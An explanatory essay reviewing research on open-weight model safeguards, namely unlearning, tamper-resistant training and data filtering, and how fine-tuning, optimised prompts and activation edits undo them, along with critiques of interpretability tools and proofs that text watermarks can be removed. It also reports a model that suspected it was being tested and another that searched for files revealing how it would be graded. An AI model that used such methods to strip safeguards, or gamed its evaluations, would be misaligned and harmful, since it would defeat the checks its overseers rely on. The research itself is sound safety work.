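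Ideally, nobody could distinguish the unlearned model from one trained without the forget set. Checking that directly would mean training the second model, so researchers usually test the unlearned model's knowledge instead. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but leave out the hazardous details. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. A second test checks whether the model has kept its general knowledge.

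Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether a low score meant the model had lost the knowledge. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model that scored 64.4 per cent on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning. They compared RMU with NPO, which trains a model to make particular answers less likely, and with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. To detect knowledge behind a refusal, they counted the option the model rated most probable of the four as its answer.

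| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling a pattern in the model's internal numbers | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Ten examples from the retain set could not have taught the model the answers to 1,273 hazardous biology questions, so the model must have retained most of the knowledge. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered completely. RMU, then the leading unlearning method for hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo by fine-tuning than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was harder to undo, but it lowered the general knowledge score more, from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent.

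RMU's inventors had assumed an attacker without access to the weights and had reported that fine-tuning on the forget set undid the method, so some of these attacks went beyond what they had claimed. The attack in the last row of the table is more damaging to their claim, because anyone could have typed in the text that Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find. RMU's inventors had reported that the method withstood the standard version of this attack.

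Deeb and Roger designed a cleaner test of whether a model retains knowledge after unlearning. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Retraining could not teach the model those 157, so any it got right must have survived the unlearning.

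The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge that Llama 3 had acquired in its original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods tested, counting only versions that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other subjects. Stronger unlearning lowered that accuracy further, and retraining still often recovered the facts.

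Two of the three methods worked better on facts that the researchers had only just taught the model. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years and then applied unlearning, these two methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts so that the researcher knows exactly what the model has learned. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may make a method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

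### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety, Gray Swan AI and several universities, tried to make a safeguard that keeps working when someone fine-tunes the model. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains the model against simulated attacks.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round of training after that, software copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps in the main experiments. It then measures how much hazardous knowledge the attacked copy shows and adjusts the original model so that the next attack will achieve less. A second term in the calculation keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was. In symbols, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

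λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ),

where E is an average over the simulated attacks, L₁ is low when an attacked copy remains ignorant, L₂ is low when the unattacked model remains useful, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Success means a low score on hazardous questions after attack and a high score on everything else. The second condition matters because a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by overwriting it with noise.

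The team ran 750 rounds of training on a version of Llama 3 and then attacked it in 26 ways, by default with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent on the biology questions. RMU reduced this to 31.2 per cent, but attacks raised it to an average of 64.9. TAR reduced it to 28.1 per cent, and attacks raised it to an average of only 35.2. However, TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks worked 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

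Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, repeated three of the attacks on the model the TAR team had released. They used the team's own code and ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45 per cent. Those results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw. But the highest of the five scores exceeded 60 per cent for all three attacks, so one failed run is weak evidence that a safeguard will hold.

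Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise. Its inventors had reported that a model with this defence still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, they tried three settings with five runs each. At two of the settings, the worst run produced a model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

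Attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a widely used public training program instead of the inventors' own. They then looked at why TAR stopped some attacks and found that the attacker's training became unstable in its first few steps. Once they adjusted the settings to prevent this, the attack worked reliably. TAR had partly disrupted the attack without removing the weakness, as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

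The average that the TAR team reported also hid the worst failures. Qi and colleagues examined an earlier version of the paper, which claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and to 28 adversaries. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 adversaries used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used a very common kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. Those two largely defeated the safeguard but barely affected the average, even though someone who wants to misuse the model would choose one of them.

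The current version of the TAR paper makes a narrower claim, of resistance to "hundreds of steps", and lists 26 adversaries. Its main text does not explain the change, though it cites the re-evaluation and thanks several of the researchers behind it for discussions. The TAR team had also released a second version of the model. The first had scored above 45 per cent on the biology questions when Qi and colleagues just formatted them as a chat. The second version fixed this but had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

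### From hidden knowledge to missing knowledge

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on only its retain set, and its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of its harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious about saying that a model has "forgotten" or "unlearned" something, because a model may score poorly on a test for many other reasons.

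Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the final weights have zero mutual information with it. For example, if unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the weights should be the same had it been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, apart from the random variation in any training run. If the weights would differ predictably, the model still contains the fact, even if it never outputs it.

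Hidden knowledge takes little effort to recover because the attacker only has to remove whatever is hiding it. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. Deeb and Roger's test can detect hidden knowledge, but passing it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might also pass. The test also works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming.

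The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. Deeb and Roger had dismissed this as impractical because it would mean filtering an enormous amount of text and retraining the model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, did it on a modest scale. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the hazardous biology.

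Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, and about 91 per cent contained too few to need further checking. A classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classed as hazardous. The process used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those in the main stage of training.

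The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge and much worse on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about that subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this over ten times better than models with circuit breakers or similar safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, as one would expect if that knowledge was absent.

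The study also found that a model can score 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, with no knowledge of biology, by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model could not compare the options. Good guessing might explain some earlier results, such as the 45 per cent that the first TAR model scored in chat format, but it does not easily explain the scores above 60 per cent after fine-tuning.

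### What filtering cannot do

A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they showed the models the relevant summary, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered model. This matters for any model that can search the web, though a person with a search engine could find the same page. Adding circuit breakers stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

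Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested such models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect that being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise information, so removing documents does not prevent it. They also tried teaching their models false biology, but this had no clear benefit over filtering alone.

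These models were small and not trained for conversation, and the exam covered proxies for dangerous knowledge. The researchers who built the safeguard also chose the attacks, as in the first tests of TAR. They say that stronger attacks probably exist, and they released the models so that others could look for such attacks.

Even taken at face value, 10,000 steps is not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end AI chips. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200. That is for a failed attack, so a successful one would cost more. But O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money.

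The post calculates how high this cost would have to be today for a safeguard to keep it above $10,000 for three years. If computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, which allows only for better hardware, the cost today would have to be 10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. If better algorithms raise the yearly factor to 4.2, it would have to be about $740,000. These figures are about 140 and 3,700 times the $200 that filtering is known to have withstood. The post describes the faster rate as a rough extrapolation.

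Larger models cost more per step to fine-tune, which helps the defender, but they also learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker. The post reports finding no published measurements of which effect is stronger. For a model 100 times larger than those in the study, the cost of an attack would have to grow slightly faster than the model's size to reach the first target, and nearly as fast as the square of its size to reach the second.

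Attackers would have to pay for training data as well as computing, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the real obstacle. They point out that making the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than these harmless stand-ins, and nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. Neither the $200 nor the $200,000 is therefore a good guide to the cost of a real attack.

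*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that a model could contain no information about a subject and still learn it quickly. It measures tamper resistance by how many steps of fine-tuning it takes to bring the model's error on the attacker's data below a chosen level. The paper also observes that mutual information is a property of the whole process of sampling data and training, not of one finished set of weights. A developer therefore cannot certify a particular release by showing that its training removed the information.

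### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of programs for measuring what a model can do with its safeguards removed, found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were running thorough tests of this kind. Meta, for example, generally published no figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. The next month, OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b and reported such a test on the larger one.

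OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for both gpt-oss models, reusing filters from an earlier model, and had trained them to refuse harmful requests. It did not rely on either safeguard when deciding whether to release the models. Acting as attackers, its staff fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and chemistry and another for hacking, making each as dangerous as they could. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities.

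OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers anything new in biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model with no special training performed nearly as well as the maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's paper on the method, also compares the maliciously trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and reports that the results contributed to the decision to release.

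This approach avoids the problem that defeated TAR because the argument for release is that the model is too weak to do serious harm even without its safeguards. That argument will fail once a model is capable enough. The comparison with existing models also has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps could add up to a large one without any of them looking significant.

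OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers, which makes its result more convincing. But it also chose the tests, set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it. Outside safety experts commented on the fine-tuning method, and OpenAI says it acted on some of their feedback. An appendix to the model card lists the recommendations the company adopted and those it did not. Publishing the ones it did not adopt exposes OpenAI to criticism it could have avoided, but lets other researchers run the checks it declined.

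Other developers have been slow to follow. A year later, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there was no other leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Meanwhile, open-weight models have improved. In February 2026, *TamperBench* (2026) put the best of them only several months behind the best closed models. Some developers of those closed models had warned that their models might be crossing dangerous thresholds.

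### Open-weight safeguards in 2026

Testing has become more systematic since Qi and colleagues published their results. *TamperBench* describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which every team chooses its own attacks and measures. It offers a common set of both, with nine kinds of tampering, and applies it to 21 models. *TamperTest*, from the 2026 ICLR conference, measures a model's behaviour throughout an attack, not only before and after it, which shows whether a safeguard fails at once or gradually.

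Policy advice has changed more slowly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, still recommends TAR and unlearning to developers as promising directions, though it calls them early-stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It says major developers have begun using tamper-resistant training, data filtering and similar techniques in models they release, but nobody can yet reliably measure how well these would withstand real attackers.

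The newest research suggests that attackers may not need to fine-tune a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal numbers with far fewer resources. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, from the same conference, reports two such attacks on defences designed to survive fine-tuning. The attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests from less than 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent, depending on the defence and the test. Rating a safeguard only by the number of fine-tuning steps it survives could therefore miss its weakness to attacks that, like these two, involve no training.

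## Checks on whether interpretability methods show what they claim

Even when nobody is attacking it, an interpretability method can produce output that looks informative but reflects something other than what the user wants to know. Gradient masking is similarly misleading because it makes a weak defence look strong. The error is hard to spot in interpretability because nobody knows in advance what the right answer looks like inside a large model. A deception detector that has learned to recognise something other than deception would falsely reassure the people relying on it.

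Researchers use two main checks. The first is a control in which the method ought to fail, such as running it on a model that has learned nothing and seeing whether the output still looks convincing. The second is a comparison with a simple baseline, a well-understood way of doing the same job that takes little compute. If the baseline does equally well, the theory behind the new method probably does not explain its success.

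### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest version shows the gradient of the classifier's score for a label with respect to each pixel. Researchers who developed more elaborate versions often judged them by eye, so a map that neatly outlined the bird in a photograph seemed good.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a Google Brain study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This removes what the classifier learned in training, so its saliency map should look very different from the original.

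Maps made from plain gradients changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the classifier, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back, produced almost the same map however much of the classifier they destroyed. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided BackProp.

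Integrated gradients and a related method had mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the picture, so the outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation. But which pixels counted for and against the label changed almost immediately, and someone looking at the maps could easily have missed this.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the training pictures' labels and trained a classifier to memorise the shuffled labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the classifier had learned no real connection between digits and labels. Maps from the methods that failed also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a classifier.

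These tests can disqualify a method, but a map that passes may still be a poor explanation, because passing shows only that the map depends on what the classifier has learned. The failures are also less general than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task. When it used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed. Researchers still use the original test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier.

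### Contrast-consistent search

Language models sometimes produce false statements even when they contain the information needed to answer correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read the correct answer from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They wanted a method that needed no labelled examples, because people may be unable to supply correct labels once models contain information that people lack.

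Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it. One, x⁺, ends in "Yes" and the other, x⁻, ends in "No". CCS records the model's activations for each text. It then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to remove the obvious difference between the two groups. Finally it trains a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each text a probability p of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

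[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving both 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

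Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80 per cent. They argued that CCS works because truth has a logical consistency that few other features of a model are likely to share.

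### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe gives x⁺ the value h and x⁻ the value 1 − h, so its final answer to each question is h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two values is always 0.

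The loss requires the probe to label one of the two answers to each question true and the other false, but it does not constrain which. For 10 questions there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign the labels, and all of them score perfectly. A second theorem shows that reversing a trained probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves a slightly corrected version of the loss unchanged.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and may be unable to express many properties. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research therefore tested what CCS finds in practice.

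Researchers tested CCS on film reviews, asking whether each was positive or negative and adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. They trained probes from 50 random starting points. On DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and a substantial number of them detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the text repeated her opinion several times.

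A reader commenting under *Discussion*, the team's blog post about the work, questioned the banana result because the word appears in both texts of a pair. A probe that simply detected the word would give both texts the same score and have a high loss. The team replied that the probe had learned whether exactly one of two things is true: the text ends in "Banana", or it contains the negative answer. That combination takes opposite values in the two texts, so it has a low loss, and subtracting the averages does not remove it.

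CCS also did little better than a simple baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data varies most and makes no use of logical consistency. PCA gave similar answers to CCS when applied to the difference between the two texts' activations. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing that PCA had been 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the original paper's own results. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from comparing pairs of texts, and little from the loss.

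### The defence of CCS and its successors

Huben had already raised the problem of competing features in December 2022, the month the CCS paper appeared, suggesting in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* that a model might contain many truth-like features. Burns replied by email that the method "empirically just seems" to work instead of finding something stranger, and Huben accepted this. The reply was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the experiments with Banana and Alice later undermined it.

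Burns also gave a more general defence in a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge …” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, arguing that methods without human labels are more likely to keep working once models know more than people. Burns added that there might be other truth-like features, but if there were only a few, someone could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people when it predicts text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth.

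Their evidence for this last point is weaker. A probe that appears to track Alice's opinion might only be detecting whether two words in the text match. The team also tested whether CCS would find the beliefs of people with particular political views, and got inconsistent results. In another experiment, Alice always answered wrongly about companies, and almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answers that would be expected from her. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three other models.

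Laurito and colleagues also proposed a fix, which groups the pairs of texts by similarity and subtracts the averages within each group. This removes the effect of a distraction that separates the groups. When random words were added, the fix raised CCS accuracy on one model from 53 to 77 per cent and the PCA method's accuracy from 51 to 81 per cent. A probe trained with labels scored 94 per cent. They acknowledge that the fix does not distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

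*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates CCS so that it can handle several features at once. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found the original problem in a wider range of methods, including some that train a probe on easy questions with known answers. One test used public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining methods sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable.

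### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to break a model's activations down into concepts that people can understand. Each number in an activation usually contributes to many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, often called features or latents, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

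(reconstruction error) + λ × (number of features in use),

where λ determines how strongly it favours short descriptions. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "question marks" or "deception".

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) output against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore reported a test of SAEs on a practical task, detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot was harmful. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had published a collection of them, GemmaScope, for Google's Gemma models.

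The baseline was a linear probe trained on the model's full activations. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 requests, some wrapped in jailbreaks or in harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-looking text. They tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and instructions that had not appeared in training. They expected the SAE to do better on these unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

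The linear probe did better on the unfamiliar requests, giving a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

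SAEs did help in one way, when a feature led the team to a flaw in its training data. The questions were all harmless and the harmful requests were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs.

In the same post, the team said it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for now. It considered its own results "not enough to pivot on their own" and cited negative findings from other projects. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had found that SAEs sometimes beat other methods on a single dataset, but that adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. They had also found that simple methods could find flaws in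 training data too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

### The case for keeping sparse autoencoders

One reader of the DeepMind post objected that the comparison was unfair because an SAE's features contain less information than the original activations, and a linear probe trained on clean labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined. The concept the model uses may be slightly different. A fairer test might be whether SAE features can predict what the model will do next. This objection is a good reason not to judge SAEs in general by this result, but someone who needs to detect harmful requests would still choose the probe.

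Sam Marks, who had worked on applications of SAEs, argued in the same discussion that they are most useful when suitable labelled data does not exist. For example, an occupation classifier may rely on gender, and its developer may have no examples that separate gender from occupation. Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to remove the gender information without such examples. Marks acknowledged that a simple technique based on deleting words also did well on this task, which weakened the result as evidence.

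Peng, Movva and colleagues accept in their 2026 ICML paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that SAEs may be worse for working with known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Most of the negative results concern known concepts, which explains how both sides can have good evidence.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about discovery. It tested SAEs on artificial data created from a known set of features. According to the version presented at ICML, three of the four leading types of SAE found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right concepts. However, artificial data may differ from a real model's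 activations in ways that matter, and a tool that finds a small share of the unknown concepts could still be useful.

### Use in pre-release audits

Anthropic has continued to use SAEs when it examines models before release. Its 2025 report on tests of one model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. In 100 invented situations that tempted it to misbehave, the model said it suspected a test more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved.

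Anthropic suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to this suspicion. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from a simpler method, which subtracts the activations for one sentence from those for a contrasting one. Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8 or 9 per cent at most.

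Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so Anthropic also suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features with the same strength. The model did not misbehave in any of those runs. This control, in which the method should fail, makes the result considerably more convincing, but it does not show that SAEs were necessary. In a further experiment with longer conversations, one SAE feature and one direction from the simpler method each increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions mixed suspicion of a test with ethical behaviour.

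In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using SAEs on a larger scale during training. Software flagged transcripts in which features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts were unusually active, and staff reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded. The flagged cases show that SAEs can find real problems. They don't show that SAEs are the best tool for this, because Anthropic had chosen most of the concepts in advance, and linear probes have done better on that kind of task.

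The same report shows that a feature's label does not reliably predict its effects. When Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", a model that had been searching for login credentials became more likely to refuse the task. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. They also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training.

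### How soon the critiques changed research plans

DeepMind lowered the priority of SAEs as soon as its own staff had negative results, and announced the change in the post that reported them. The team published the work informally because they did not think it suited a paper. Proposed conference tracks for critiques would address this problem. Other people's findings also contributed to the change in priority, but not all of those people were outsiders. Kantamneni and Engels did their study in a research programme under Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the study and the post. The two studies are therefore less independent than their separate publication suggests. Their conclusions are still credible, because the researchers had built the method they criticised or hoped to vindicate it.

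The critics at DeepMind had not developed CCS, but they had been keen to use it and had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector. By December 2023, they thought it more than 95 per cent likely that CCS would not directly help to make AI systems safe. Others had published the main objections between December 2022 and July 2023, the first of them about a year before DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind may have changed its plans before it said so publicly.

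These few cases suggest that a critique takes effect fastest when the people who run the test also decide what to work on next, and that it has less influence on other organisations. Thirteen months after DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority, Anthropic reported its first use of SAEs to monitor training on that scale.

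## Mathematical proofs of what filters and watermarks cannot do

An experiment can only break a method that somebody has built, so when Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 defences, they did not show that a thirteenth would fail. A proof can cover every method of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, but only where its assumptions are true. A proof that every method fails is also stronger than a proof that a failing case exists, such as Farquhar and colleagues' proof that misleading CCS probes exist.

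Text watermarks are a good place to start because the arithmetic is simple and there is a proof of the stronger type.

### A watermark made of word choices

A language model writes one token at a time and can often choose among several suitable ones. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use this freedom to hide a pattern in the text. Before each token, their software applies a scrambling function to the previous token and uses the result to pick a random share γ of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then slightly raises the scores of the tokens on the list, so the model chooses them more often when several tokens would fit. The increase is usually too small to change the choice when only one token fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The list changes with the previous token, and if the function uses a secret key, outsiders cannot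 tell which tokens it favours.

The detector does not need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the list at each position and counts the listed tokens. In a text of T tokens by someone who knows nothing about the lists, about γT tokens will be on them by chance. If the actual count is g, the score is

z = (g − γT)/√(γ(1 − γ)T),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

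If a text has 200 tokens and each list contains half the vocabulary, then T = 200 and γ = 0.5. An unmarked text would have about 100 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A watermarked text with 140 listed tokens scores 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high. When someone rewrites the watermarked text, each new word chosen without regard to the list has an even chance of being listed, so the count moves back towards 100. If 110 listed tokens remain, the score is 10/7.07, or about 1.4. Roughly one unmarked text in 12 would score at least that high, so the detector's result is no longer useful.

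Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which should produce about three false positives per 100,000 unmarked texts. In one test with a small model and 200-token texts, this threshold caught 98.4 per cent of watermarked texts and flagged no human-written ones. Most of the missed texts were ones where the model had little choice of words, such as memorised passages. They calculated that even an attacker who knew the lists would have to change about a quarter of a long text to remove the watermark.

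Their threat model covered attackers whose own models were much weaker than the watermarked one, since someone with an equally good unwatermarked model would have no reason to use the watermarked one. It left out people who rewrite the text by hand.

### The argument of *Watermarks in the Sand*

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text or image significantly worse. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

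- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

Suppose an attacker starts with a watermarked essay, makes a small random change, keeps it if the essay is no worse, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. Under the second assumption, the essay eventually becomes close to a random draw from all the good essays on the topic, whatever the starting essay was. The company chose its secret key independently of these changes, so the final essay has no connection to the key. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of essays written without the key, it has about a 1 per cent chance of flagging this one.

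The company cannot stop the attack by making the detector more sensitive, because the detector would then wrongly flag more text by honest writers. Keeping the key secret does not help either, because the attacker does not need the key or need to know which watermarking method the company chose.

The attacker can also change the essay's meaning, as long as the final version deserves the same grade as the original. This allows more freedom than ordinary paraphrasing, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, had mixed results in earlier tests because it often left some phrases intact.

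The formal theorem in the main text is weaker than this sketch. The second assumption there covers only answers of at least median quality, so success is guaranteed only about half the time. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the guaranteed success rate is about 45 per cent. Extending the assumption to almost all answers raises that rate to nearly 90 per cent.

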